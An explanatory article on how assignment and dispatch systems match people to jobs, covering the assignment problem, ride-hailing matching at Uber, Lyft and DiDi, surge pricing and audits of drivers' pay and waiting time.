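# AI systems that assign people to roles and tasks: what they optimize and how they fail

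## What an assignment system does

An assignment system is software that decides, or recommends, which person does which job or fills which post. Ride-hailing companies use them to send drivers to passengers, shops to fill their rotas, hospitals to recruit trainee doctors, and armies to post their officers. The assignee is the person who gets the job. The operator is the platform, employer or service that runs the system and sets its goal. Operators and assignees usually share some goals, such as keeping drivers busy, since neither earns money from an idle driver. They disagree about others, but the same assignment has to serve both.

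Assignment is quickest in ride-hailing, where the platform has seconds to pick a driver after a passenger requests a car. This real-time assignment is called dispatch. Uber used to match each request immediately with the closest free driver. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* shows the problem with this method in an example with two cars and two riders, where one rider waits two minutes and the other nine. If the software holds the requests for a few seconds and considers them together before assigning the cars, each rider waits four minutes, and the total wait drops from 11 minutes to 8. Uber says it aims to shorten the average wait for everyone.

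Shift scheduling happens days or weeks ahead. A supermarket might need two cashiers on Saturday evening and have five available. Its software fills the rota using a forecast of customers for each hour, each cashier's contracted hours and the times each has marked as free. The manager may want the cheapest rota that covers the tills, while a cashier with a small child may care far more about working the same evenings every week.

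The stakes for one person are much higher with a hospital post. New doctors in the United States seek their training posts through the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Applicants rank training programs, programs rank applicants, and software turns the two sets of lists into final, binding matches (NRMP, *The Matching Algorithm*). In 2026, 48,050 applicants submitted certified lists, programs offered 44,344 positions, and 79.8% of those applicants got a first-year post (Garvey, 2026, *Largest Match Day on record*).

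The US Army fills officers' posts in a similar way, with the large difference that Army staff first decide which vacancies to fill. *Officers* (Sherwood, 2024) describes two rounds a year. Each opens with a conference where staff make this decision, following guidance that puts some units ahead of others. Officers then rank the units they would like to join, and the units rank the officers.

### The assignment problem

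All four cases contain the same mathematical problem. In *The Problem of Classification of Personnel* (1950), an early statement of the problem that came out of wartime personnel work, the psychologist Robert Thorndike distinguished it from ordinary selection. A medical school with 1,000 applicants and 100 places picks the best and rejects the rest, but an army has to use every recruit who meets the minimum standard, so it must decide who does which job. Thorndike looked for the assignment with the highest average success across all the jobs, and pointed out that some people would have to take a job other than the one they were best at.

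In modern notation, v(i,j) is the value to the operator of giving person i job j, and x(i,j) is 1 if person i gets job j and 0 if not. The operator chooses the x's to

maximize the sum of v(i,j) x(i,j) over all pairs,

with each person and each job used at most once. The sum is the objective, meaning the quantity that the system is built to make as large (or, with waiting times or costs, as small) as possible. The rules that every acceptable answer must obey are the constraints. Real systems add more of them, such as a licence for a certain vehicle or a minimum rest between shifts.

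The table shows an example with three workers, A, B and C, and three jobs. It gives the operator's value for each worker-job pair and, in the last column, each worker's ranking of the jobs by preference.

| Worker | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Worker's ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2, 1, 3 |

There are six ways to fill all three jobs.

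| Assignment | Operator's total | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B3, C2 | 19 | last choice | last choice | first choice |
| A2, B1, C3 | 18 | second choice | first choice | last choice |
| A3, B1, C2 | 17 | first choice | first choice | first choice |
| A2, B3, C1 | 16 | second choice | last choice | second choice |
| A1, B2, C3 | 15 | last choice | second choice | last choice |
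| A3, B2, C1 | 11 | first choice | second choice | second choice |

The operator's best assignment scores 19 but gives two of the three workers the job they like least. Another assignment scores 17 and gives all three their first choice. A system that uses only v(i,j) can't take this into account, because the sum leaves out the workers' preferences, which are in the last column of the first table.

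Listing every possible assignment works for three people but soon becomes impractical as the group grows. Ten people can be assigned to ten jobs in more than three and a half million ways. When Thorndike took the problem to a mathematician, the mathematician replied that the number of permutations was finite, so one had only to try them all. In 1955, the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a practical solution, which he called the Hungarian method.

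The small example shows the central idea of Kuhn's method. Workers A, B and C get the numbers 4, 3 and 2, and jobs 1, 2 and 3 get 6, 4 and 0. For every pair, the worker's number plus the job's number is at least the pair's value. B and job 1, for example, add up to 9 and have a value of 9, while B and job 2 add up to 7 and have a value of 4. A full assignment uses each worker and each job exactly once, so its total value can't exceed the sum of all six numbers, which is 19. The assignment A1, B3, C2 reaches 19, so no other assignment can beat it. The method adjusts such numbers step by step until some assignment meets the bound, without checking every possible assignment. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft gathers its open requests and free drivers every few seconds and solves a huge version of the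 same problem. The paper names Kuhn's method as one suitable tool.

The computation works well, but somebody has to choose the values it uses. Azagirre and colleagues write that Lyft can weight each possible match to suit its goals, and that most improvements to its matching over the years came from carefully choosing the weights and which pairs to consider. Changing the weights can move many people. In Thorndike's example with three men and three jobs, counting one job three times as heavily as the others moved every man to a different job.

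At the time of assignment, the operator often cannot observe the outcome it wants, so it uses a measurable proxy, such as minutes to pickup for good service or an aptitude score for later performance. The software optimizes the proxy, and whether the operator gets the outcome it wanted depends on how closely the two are correlated.

### How the assignees' interests enter

An operator can account for workers' preferences by including them in the total it maximizes. Suppose a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0, and the operator adds w times the points to its own total. The assignment A1, B3, C2 now scores 19 + 2w, and A3, B1, C2 scores 17 + 6w. The second scores higher only when w is greater than one half. Below that weight, the preferences are part of the objective but don't change which assignment is chosen.

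Thorndike already allowed "success" to include job satisfaction. Dispatch systems usually measure the worker's benefit in money. *Reinforcement learning for ridesharing* (Qin, Zhu and Ye, 2022), a survey of work on systems that learn from feedback, found that research on matching typically aims at total driver income together with service quality. Lyft's weights likewise estimate the extra earnings, now and later in the day, that a driver can expect from a given trip. Drivers' earnings therefore count in the objective, but only as a total, which can rise while some drivers' earnings fall. Lyft's formula also counts a trip's fare as the driver's reward, so the same term tracks the platform's revenue too.

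A constraint works differently, because it must hold however much the total would gain from breaking it. If the example forbids giving workers their last choice, only A can take job 3. The best remaining assignment is A3, B1, C2, which lowers the operator's total by two points. If the values were ten times larger, the rule would lower the total by 20 points and would still hold. Constraints can also be impossible to satisfy. If all three workers put job 3 last, it can't be filled without breaking the rule. Many constraints protect the operator. The Army's conference on vacancies imposes one, since an officer's ranking counts only among the posts that the Army has already decided to fill.

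The third route is the preference list, a participant's ranking of the posts, or the people, they could be matched with. In the hospital match, these lists determine the whole result, and the organization that runs it doesn't judge which doctor should work where. The three workers above could be assigned from their lists alone, since each has a different first choice. When participants share a first choice, the system needs a way to decide between them. The hospital match uses the programs' own rankings, through a procedure known as deferred acceptance. The Army has piloted a match without this second set of rankings for captains who have not yet held the command or staff job that all captains need. Sherwood reports that using only the officers' preferences also spared units from interviewing hundreds of candidates in six weeks.

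Some systems have none of these, and workers' interests then count only because people can refuse or leave. *Stable Matching on the Job?* (Cowgill, Davis and colleagues, 2024) includes this in its model of a company that assigns staff to divisions. The company multiplies the value of each match by the probability that both the worker and the division's manager will accept it, and a match produces nothing if either of them leaves it.

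In the three-worker example, this protects A and B but not C. If anyone with a last-choice job quits with probability q, the assignment A1, B3, C2 is worth 19 − 13q, because the operator could lose A's 10 points and B's 3. A2, B1, C3 is worth 18 − q. Once q exceeds one in twelve, the second assignment is worth more to the operator. It spares A and B their last choices but gives C the job C likes least. C is as free to quit as the others, but C's departure from job 3 would lose the operator only one point. The assignment that suits everyone is still worth 17, so it never beats the second assignment and ties with it only if quitting is certain.

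The value of the freedom to refuse an assignment depends on when a person can use it. A driver can decline one trip and wait for the next, but a doctor has to refuse a program in advance, by leaving it off the list, because the match is binding once the software has run.

### Four kinds of failure

When an assignment system produces bad results, the right fix depends on the cause. Four causes are common, and a system can have more than one.

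Sometimes the operator maximizes **a wrong proxy**, a measure that no longer matches its own goal. In ride-hailing, sending the nearest free driver is meant to keep pickups short, but it can lengthen them when free drivers are scarce. The nearest one may be far away, and the long drive to the pickup takes up time in which that driver could have served someone else. This makes free drivers scarcer still, so the next pickup is longer. Economists call this spiral the wild goose chase. Azagirre and colleagues describe the usual remedy as waiting for a better match or even rejecting some requests. Dropping the bad proxy benefits the operator as much as the riders and drivers, and the operator's goal stays the same.

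An assignment system can optimize its objective correctly and still serve the wrong party, and better measurement does not help in this case. The assignment worth 19 in the example contains no error and is the best one for the operator, but it leaves two workers worse off. Cowgill and colleagues found the same problem in a large organization's internal job market. They used the firm's scoring of how well each person suited each job to compute the assignment the firm would prefer. It was 33% more valuable to the firm than a random assignment within job categories, but workers ranked it about as highly as a random one. The employer may be entitled to that choice, and the 33% is a real gain, but there is no reason to expect a more accurate score to make the staff happier with the assignment.

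**Strategic behaviour.** Participants respond to the system's rules, so it ends up working with distorted information or making offers that people turn down. At airports, ride-hailing drivers sensibly hold out for better fares. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue* reports that drivers take an average of ten seconds to decline a trip. A passenger with an unattractive fare has therefore waited two minutes after twelve drivers decline, and many passengers cancel. Workers who are free to quit also have a reason to act strategically. In the three-worker example, A and B do better if the operator believes they might leave, whether or not they would.

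The operator's own managers also game the system. *From Participation to Domination* (Prueitt, 2026), by a recent career manager at the Army's personnel command, reports that some units ask officers for past evaluations in interviews, which is against the rules of the process. It cites a 2024 study of more than 130 officers in which 46% felt that units were not genuine. That figure does not show how many units misled anyone, but suspicion alone does damage, because an officer who distrusts what a unit says has less information to use when ranking it.

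**Harm that the system does not measure.** Lyft tested its new matching method by switching it on and off across its markets. Azagirre and colleagues report that requests for which Lyft found no driver fell 13%, riders' cancellations fell 3%, five-star ratings rose 1% and revenue rose by more than $30 million a year. The paper also says that drivers gained better earning opportunities, but none of the four figures measures drivers' hourly pay or unpaid waiting time, and all four results could have occurred even if pay fell.

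Measures of satisfaction can also miss changes to the jobs themselves. The U.S. Army's *More than half of officers receive top choice in first ATAP cycle* reported that more than 55% of officers got their first choice in the first full cycle of its Talent Alignment Process (ATAP), for which over 14,000 officers were eligible. Prueitt describes jobs that changed dramatically during the Army's reviews, sometimes after the interviews. An officer who ranked such a job first and received it would count as a success in the Army's figure, even if it was no longer the job they had discussed with their family.

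## How ride-hailing and delivery platforms dispatch jobs

Dispatch software works in short cycles, and Lyft runs a separate cycle for each region, according to *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026). The Chinese company DiDi was matching tens of millions of requests a day when *Ride-Hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* appeared. At that volume, people can set the rules but can't review each match before it happens.

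A cycle begins with a list of open requests and a list of available drivers. The software first removes pairs that break a rule, such as those where the pickup is too far away or the passenger ordered a larger car. It then gives each remaining pair a weight for how good the match would be and picks the set of pairs with the highest total weight. This is the assignment problem from the three-worker example. Mathematicians also call it maximum-weight bipartite matching. "Bipartite" means that every pair joins members of two separate groups, in this case requests and drivers. Drivers and requests are seldom equal in number, so some stay unmatched until the next cycle.

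The platform then sends the offers to drivers. A driver who accepts heads for the pickup. If the driver declines or lets the offer lapse, the request goes back into the pool, and the platform offers it to someone else in a later cycle. The driver or the customer may still cancel after the driver accepts.

The weights therefore have to account for offers that don't lead to a completed trip. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual industrial method. Separate models predict, for each driver-passenger pair, how likely the driver is to answer, how likely the passenger is to cancel after that, and how likely the driver is to cancel. A hand-written formula then combines these predictions with business terms such as pickup time and the platform's revenue.

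Food delivery adds a third party, the restaurant. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) describes one matching approach for both drivers and couriers, but on Uber Eats the software also accounts for food preparation time, since a courier who arrives early has to wait.

### Why platforms hold requests before matching them

Suppose driver 1 is 2 minutes from rider X and 3 minutes from rider Y, while driver 2 is 4 minutes from X and 9 minutes from Y. X requests a ride first. Nearest-driver dispatch immediately sends driver 1 to X, so only driver 2 is left when Y requests one a few seconds later. The drivers spend a total of 2 + 9 = 11 minutes reaching the riders. If the software waits until both requests are in, it can send driver 2 to X and driver 1 to Y, which reduces the total to 4 + 3 = 7 minutes.

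Driver 1 is the closest driver for both riders, but without driver 1, X waits two minutes longer and Y waits six minutes longer. The nearest-driver rule ignores this difference and assigns driver 1 to whoever asked first. Batching, which means holding the requests and matching them together, takes the difference into account and assigns driver 1 to Y. X then waits four minutes instead of two, but the drivers benefit because together they spend four minutes less on the way to pickups.

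How much batching saves depends on the length of the wait. If Y asks ten seconds after X, a five-second window misses the better match. A longer window catches more of these cases, but Azagirre and colleagues point out that riders then wait longer to learn who is coming and when, and may look for another way to travel. Lyft can improve some early matches by reassigning the driver to a different rider afterwards. It also often matches drivers who are still carrying a passenger, which gives it more cars to choose from.

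In Brazil, DiDi delays some matches between drivers and ride requests in case a better driver becomes free. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes the system, which sorts driver-request pairs into tiers by how badly each match is likely to turn out and delays the worse tiers for longer. It learns the tiers from a score that adds one point for a completed trip and subtracts some for a cancellation. The score subtracts more when the passenger cancels than when the driver does because, according to the paper, bad experiences on the passenger's side are harder to predict from past data. The heavier penalty also helps drivers, since a passenger who cancels after a driver accepts wastes that driver's time. A separate limit caps how often the system may delay trips that would have gone ahead anyway. In randomized tests, completed trips and drivers' income rose and passengers cancelled less,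 and DiDi now uses the system across its Brazilian market.

### What a destination is worth

Batching accounts for only the next few seconds, but a trip also changes the driver's location. A driver who drops off a passenger in a quiet suburb may wait a long time for the next job. Dispatch systems allow for this with a value function, V, which estimates the future earnings from having a driver at a given place and time. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers who log on in Oakland at 7 a.m. One earns $300 before logging off and the other $150, so V for Oakland at 7 a.m. is the average, $225.

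The weight of a trip is then

fare + γ^Δt V(destination) − V(origin).

The last two terms measure how much the trip improves or worsens the driver's position. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so raising it to the power of the trip's duration, Δt, makes later earnings count for less the longer the trip takes.

Suppose a driver is at a place worth 10 and could take either of two trips of the same length, with γ^Δt = 0.9. A trip with a fare of 12 to a place worth 4 scores 12 + 3.6 − 10 = 5.6. A trip with a fare of 9 to a place worth 11 scores 9 + 9.9 − 10 = 8.9. The software ranks the second trip higher, despite its lower fare, because the driver ends up in a place worth more.

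However, V is an average over drivers, so it is the same for everyone at that place and time. The average partly accounts for people who log off early, but it doesn't distinguish them from other drivers. A driver on the last trip of the day gets 9 instead of 12 and logs off before benefiting from the better location. Lyft's formula also doesn't subtract fuel or wear on the car.

V(origin) matters when the software chooses between drivers. Suppose two drivers are equally close to the passenger with the 9-unit fare, one at a spot worth 10 and the other at a spot worth 6. The match scores 8.9 with the driver at the busier spot and 12.9 with the driver at the quieter one, so the driver at the quieter spot gets the trip. The other driver has to wait because another request is expected nearby soon. This makes sense for total earnings, but the waiting driver bears the risk that no request comes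 soon.

Lyft's software learns the values by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts its estimates after each outcome. After a match, it adds a fraction of the trip's score to V(origin). With a step size of 0.1, the trip that scored 8.9 raises V(origin) from 10 to 10.89. V(origin) falls slightly every few seconds that a driver sits idle there. Lyft's values change during the day, whereas earlier systems learned from stored data and might keep the same values for a week. In Miami, Lyft's values rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce.

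*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes DiDi's version, which runs every two seconds. The system subtracts a penalty for a long pickup and multiplies the whole weight by the probability that the trip will be completed. This probability can reverse a ranking. If the trip worth 8.9 has a 50% chance of being completed and the trip worth 5.6 has a 90% chance, their weights become 4.45 and 5.04.

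DiDi also weights each term, tuning the weights in a simulator to maximize a chosen result such as total driver income. In one city, the weight on future earnings rose from 0.57 at the start of the day to 0.99 at the end, as the software had more trips to learn from. In another city, where riders cancelled often, the best settings weighted the pickup penalty about a hundred times as heavily. The same formula can therefore lead to quite different dispatch decisions in two cities.

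### Testing the new methods

New dispatch methods are hard to test because drivers and riders share one market. If Lyft had used its new method for only half of its users, the better spread of drivers across the city would have helped the other half too, and comparing the two groups would have understated the benefit. Lyft instead ran a switchback experiment, turning the method on and off for a whole region at a time and comparing the periods.

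Azagirre and colleagues explain the design with one-hour periods. In their example, either the new or the old method is chosen at random for midnight to 1 a.m. on Monday, and the other is used for the next hour. The following week, the two are swapped, so each hour of the week is tested once with each method. Lyft discarded the data around each switch. But drivers take time to spread across a city, and most measures needed two or three hours to settle after a change, so the periods had to be longer than four hours and the test had to run for a month. The 2021 test produced the results described earlier, including the estimate of over $30 million a year in added revenue, and Lyft adopted the method in all its markets that year.

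For two weeks in five cities, DiDi switched every three hours between dispatching with its learned values and a standard method that did not look ahead. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues report that the learned values raised total driver income by more than 1.3%, with larger gains in the bigger cities. If DiDi's markets settle as slowly as Lyft's, the effects of each method would carry over into the other's three-hour periods and probably make the measured difference too small. DiDi also compared one market after a full launch with others that hadn't changed, and found a 5.3% improvement in a performance measure that the paper doesn't name.

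Uber's matching system covers more than 400 cities. According to Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, a neural network, retrained every week, estimates V, the value to a driver of being in a given place. Idle periods count as events with zero reward, so places where drivers get stuck lose value. If the network's estimates become less accurate, the matching software relies on them less. In switchback tests, driver earnings rose 0.52%, or $5.20 for someone who earns $1,000 a week, and rider cancellations fell 2.2%. Uber doesn't say whether it measured hourly or total earnings, and total earnings can rise just because drivers work longer. Uber now also uses its estimates of where drivers do well to decide where to send driverless cars.

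### What the platforms say they maximize

Uber describes its aim as reliability and efficiency across all trips and deliveries at a given moment, rather than for each one separately. For rides, Uber factors in whether a match is likely to shorten waits overall, avoid empty driving and improve the driver's chance of another request after drop-off. It tells drivers that they may get a rider who isn't the nearest. Uber does not publish how it weighs these factors, so drivers can't tell how much their chance of another job counts relative to a rider's waiting time.

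DiDi's researchers name more of the terms, including the platform's revenue, but are also moving away from formulas that a person can read. GenMatch replaces the predictions, the hand-written formula and the matching step with one model. The model takes in the whole batch and selects driver-request pairs one at a time, removing every other pair with the same driver or request after each selection. Liu, Zhang and their colleagues object that each stage of the older arrangement optimizes something different, so a better forecast of cancellations does not necessarily lead to a better assignment. Their model learns from completed trips and outperformed the alternatives in tests in five cities in DiDi's international markets.

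The new design may well dispatch better, but it makes the operator's priorities harder to inspect. DiDi could look up how much a long pickup counts in a formula, but with GenMatch it would have to vary the inputs and watch what changes. The training data also include outcomes only for pairs that DiDi offered, so there is no evidence of how matches the old system never tried would have gone.

### The wild goose chase

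Smarter weights cannot make up for a severe shortage of drivers. Past a certain point, a platform that accepts every request carries fewer passengers. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, show why with a simple count. Each working driver is idle, on the way to a pickup or carrying a passenger. If L drivers are working and I of them are idle, and if a pickup takes T minutes and a trip t minutes, the number of trips per minute is

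Q = (L − I) / (t + T).

The numerator is the number of busy drivers, and the denominator is how long each trip keeps a driver busy. The pickup time, T, rises as the number of idle drivers, I, falls. If idle drivers are spread evenly over a flat map, cutting their number to a quarter doubles the distance to the nearest one. The table shows the results for 100 drivers, 30-minute trips and a pickup time of 20/√I minutes.

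| Idle drivers | Minutes to pickup | Drivers on the way to a pickup | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 9 | 132 |
| 16 | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| 9 | 6.7 | 17 | 149 |
| 4 | 10 | 24 | 144 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 119 |

The platform completes 144 trips an hour whether 16 drivers are idle or 4. With only 4 idle, passengers wait twice as long and twice as many drivers are on their way to a pickup, so drivers do more driving for the same fares. Hardly anyone benefits, but a platform that immediately sends the nearest free driver to every request will end up in this situation if enough people request rides. When drivers complete fewer trips, they earn less and some go home. That leaves fewer than 100 drivers, and pickups get longer again.

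Castillo and colleagues looked for this pattern in Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. Their warning sign is the ratio of idle drivers to drivers on the way to a pickup. In the table, this ratio is 1.33 with 16 idle drivers and 0.17 with 4. In their theory, the chase begins when the ratio drops below a level somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5. It was below 0.5 in 11.4% of the half-hour periods and below 0.25 in 1.36%. Pickup times and riders' cancellations rose steeply at these low levels. The chase occurred even though Uber was already using the main defence against it, surge pricing, which raises fares when requests outnumber drivers.

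A price rise deters some riders, which leaves more idle drivers close to those who remain. In the model, this benefits both drivers and the platform during a "wild goose chase", when so few drivers are idle that they are sent to distant pickups. Riders who still travel pay more but wait less, so the effect on them depends on how much they mind waiting. Those who give up because of the fare lose out. Setting the price too low is much worse than setting it too high. In the calibration for Manhattan, a price 30% below the best one cut the combined benefit to riders, drivers and Uber by 41%, while a price 30% above it cut the benefit by less than 4%.

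A platform that had to charge the same price at all hours would therefore set it high enough for the busiest hour. Castillo and colleagues compared the hour before noon with the hour from 6 p.m. Relative to a single price for both, separate prices were 3% higher in the evening and 38% lower in the morning. By this comparison, surge pricing mostly makes quiet hours cheaper, at the drivers' expense. *Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) later used Uber data to compare surge pricing with a uniform price set by Uber. Surge pricing made riders better off by 3.57% of gross revenue, made drivers worse off by 0.98%, and reduced Uber's current profits by 0.50%. Drivers who work long hours lost the most, especially women.

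If Uber charged the ordinary fare at the busiest times, there might be no car within reach, but many riders still compare the surge fare with the ordinary one.

Drivers' gains from a general fare rise also shrink over time. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied Uber's fare increases. Drivers earned more per hour at first, but they then worked more hours while demand fell, so they spent a smaller share of their time carrying passengers.

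**A cap on pickup distance** leaves the fare unchanged. If the nearest free driver is too far away, the platform either declines the request or makes the rider wait until a free driver is closer. Riders far from any free car therefore get no ride, however urgent the trip, or wait without knowing for how long. The cap also makes the service less appealing, because riders like to see a car heading towards them as soon as they ask. At the time of the 2017 draft, Uber had a cap of about twenty minutes, which it used only to prevent extreme cases.

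Castillo and colleagues prefer the price rise because it turns away the riders who are willing to pay least, whereas a cap can turn away people who value the trip highly. They measure a trip's value by what the rider is willing to pay. But a nurse on a low wage may need to get to work more than a tourist needs to get to dinner, and still be the one who gives up the ride because of the price. Castillo later found that riders at all income levels benefit from surge pricing, which answers part of this objection, but the finding is only an average for each level. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, the published version of the earlier study, accepts that some changes to matching can also prevent the chase but finds that surge pricing works better. Knoepfle works for Uber, and Uber cites the research in its transparency report to support its pricing.

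### How drivers respond

The software can only propose a match. Uber says that drivers and couriers decline or ignore a significant share of their requests and can do so without penalty. The app shows them the pay before they decide and, in most markets, the pickup and drop-off locations. A driver who wants to be home by six can therefore refuse the 9-unit trip in the earlier example and hope for the 12-unit one. Many drivers also keep a competitor's app open and take whichever offer is better.

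Platforms predict which trips drivers will refuse. If a driver usually rejects short trips, the system lowers its estimate that the driver will accept one, gives that match less weight, and sends short trips to others, which may suit everyone. But DiDi's system in Brazil also uses drivers' past responses to offers, among other data, to decide which pairs of drivers and trips to hold back. Refusing one trip can therefore affect later offers even where no rule punishes it and the platform keeps no acceptance score.

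Lyft has studied offering the same request to several drivers at once. If each driver independently accepts with probability one half, offering a ride to three drivers finds at least one taker 87.5% of the time. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (Ekbatani and Niazadeh, 2026) analyses giving the ride either to the first driver who accepts or to the best match among those who accept. In simulations on Lyft's data, the companion study, *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*, found shorter matching times, fewer riders giving up and more completed trips than with one offer at a time. Choosing the first driver to accept was faster but produced worse matches than choosing the best. Notifying too many drivers could backfire because it tied up good drivers needed for other requests.

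The drawback for drivers is that accepting a trip no longer guarantees that they get it. If three drivers are offered a trip and each has a 50% chance of accepting, an average of 1.5 accept and at most one gets the ride, so about four in ten acceptances don't result in a trip for the driver.

Other drivers wait where they expect good fares, such as at airports, or drive towards those places. Uber wants some of this movement. When a concert ends, for example, higher fares are meant to draw drivers to the area and keep others online. But the fare may fall before a driver gets there. In the Manhattan data, Uber updated surge prices every two minutes, so a driver ten minutes away could face five price changes on the way.

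Location is the most important factor in Uber's matching, so a few drivers falsify their phone's GPS signal to appear somewhere more profitable. Uber's software flags cars whose reported location jumps across the city in ways that real driving can't explain. A review team then decides whether to restrict the account, and the driver can send in evidence if the team has made a mistake.

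## Drivers' pay and waiting time, and the cost of fairer dispatch

A ride-hailing platform that pays drivers only for trips gets their standby time, when they are logged in and available but have no job, for free. In the earlier example with 100 drivers, 25 were idle, pickups took 4 minutes, and the platform completed 132 trips an hour. If 70 more drivers log in while demand stays the same, about 100 are idle, the nearest one is half as far away, and pickups take 2 minutes. Passengers get better service, and the platform still pays for about 132 trips an hour. But each driver completes about 40% fewer trips per hour and, at the same fares, earns about 40% less.

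Drivers who earn too little stop logging in, which limits how far pay can fall. Higher fares attract more drivers. After the Uber fare rises that Hall and colleagues studied, drivers' hourly earnings returned to about their old level in roughly two months, while passengers waited less. Part of the extra money passengers paid therefore went to keeping more drivers waiting for trips. A platform has little reason to prevent this unless it has to pay drivers for that time.

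### The Oxford audit of Uber

Outsiders can seldom measure standby time, because the platform holds the records. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues at the University of Oxford obtained Uber's records through data protection law, which entitles people in the UK to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers and requested the data for the drivers. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The audit covers 258 UK drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

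Uber's files had no common identifier for trips, so the researchers had to link each payment to a trip by its time. They held a session with 15 drivers to decide what to measure, and several wanted waiting time counted in the calculation of hourly pay. An employment tribunal had already ruled that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available, and the UK Supreme Court upheld this in 2021. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, and pays only for that. The audit reports hourly pay both with and without waiting time.

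It compares the years before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which began in London in February 2023. Until then, Uber had taken a fixed percentage of each fare, most recently 25%. It now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The table gives average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before fuel, insurance and other costs.

| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
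|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pickups and trips only | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives roughly the share of logged-in time that drivers spent on pickups and trips, which fell from 60% to 53%. If that share had stayed at 60%, hourly pay including standby would have fallen by about 65p instead of £3.14. On these figures, drivers lost far more to extra waiting than to lower pay for the time they were busy. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for jobs than carrying passengers.

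Uber's take rate, the share of the passenger's payment that it keeps, became much more variable. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The median take rate rose from 25% to 29%, but the mean stayed at 25%.

Uber's mean take rate can stay the same while its share of the total money rises. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £40. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £12.50 of the £50. If it takes 10% of the £10 fare and 40% of the £40 fare, the mean take rate is still 25%, but Uber keeps £17. Binns and colleagues found that Uber did take a larger share of higher fares. The amount left for Uber after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a trip. However, the £8.47 figure covers January 2020 to February 2022. That period includes the pandemic and, according to the paper, a year when Uber's commission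 was still 20%, so dynamic pricing probably explains only part of the rise.

Averages across all drivers can also change because different people are driving, so the researchers looked separately at 114 drivers with data for every month from a year before the change to a year after it. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 earning less and 21 earning more. The paper calls this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, but in the printed figures it is smaller, 8% against 14%. Only the figures for all drivers are labelled as adjusted for inflation, which may explain the mismatch. If the figures for the 114 drivers are unadjusted, their real loss was more than 8%.

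The winners and losers had worked similar hours and had similar experience. Those whose pay held up had accepted somewhat more of their offers, and more of their trips paid them about 76% of the fare, but neither difference was large.

The audit also tested whether drivers could still use what they had learned about good times and places. The researchers trained a model on one year's trips to predict pay the following year, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day. They scored it by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers may be able to relearn the patterns.

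The collapse in 2023 is weaker evidence than it looks. A model trained on trips from 2017 predicted 2023 pay fairly well, with a score of 0.79, so dynamic pricing probably didn't make all the old patterns useless. Uber also changed what one of its fare fields recorded in February 2022, and a change like that can make a model's predictions much less accurate even if drivers' pay follows the same pattern as before.

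The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber said it did not recognise the figures and called some of the claims "totally false". Uber said drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it and get a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. It also said the percentage it keeps, averaged over the week, had been stable for several years. The audit's mean of 25% supports Uber's claim about its percentage, but a stable percentage is compatible with the fall in hourly pay.

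Binns and colleagues acknowledge that the 258 drivers in their sample, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, had signed up with a campaigning organisation and may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The study also can't separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes at the time. Drivers in the session complained that a recruitment drive had put thousands of new drivers on the road, which could have lengthened waits under the old fixed commission too. The audit is good evidence that these drivers' pay fell, but much weaker evidence that the pricing algorithm caused the drop.

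### American evidence on pay

US studies have concentrated on the take rate. For *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a web tool that collects trip records from drivers who link their Uber accounts. A Colorado union recruited 45 drivers, who supplied records of 76,625 trips from 2017 to 2024. Uber's take rate averaged 30%. It peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024. Calacci and colleagues believe that Uber brought variable pricing to many US markets in early 2022. If so, the take rate in this sample mostly fell after the change.

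The tool leaves out trips on which Uber lost money, so it overstates Uber's average share. Even so, surveyed drivers thought Uber's share was 55%, when the actual figure for them was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair.

A later analysis found a much higher share. Business Insider's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that Len Sherman of Columbia Business School examined nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa who had completed about 50,000 trips between them. Uber's share rose from no more than 20% about a decade ago to over 50% in some cities in 2026. Uber's own figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 21%.

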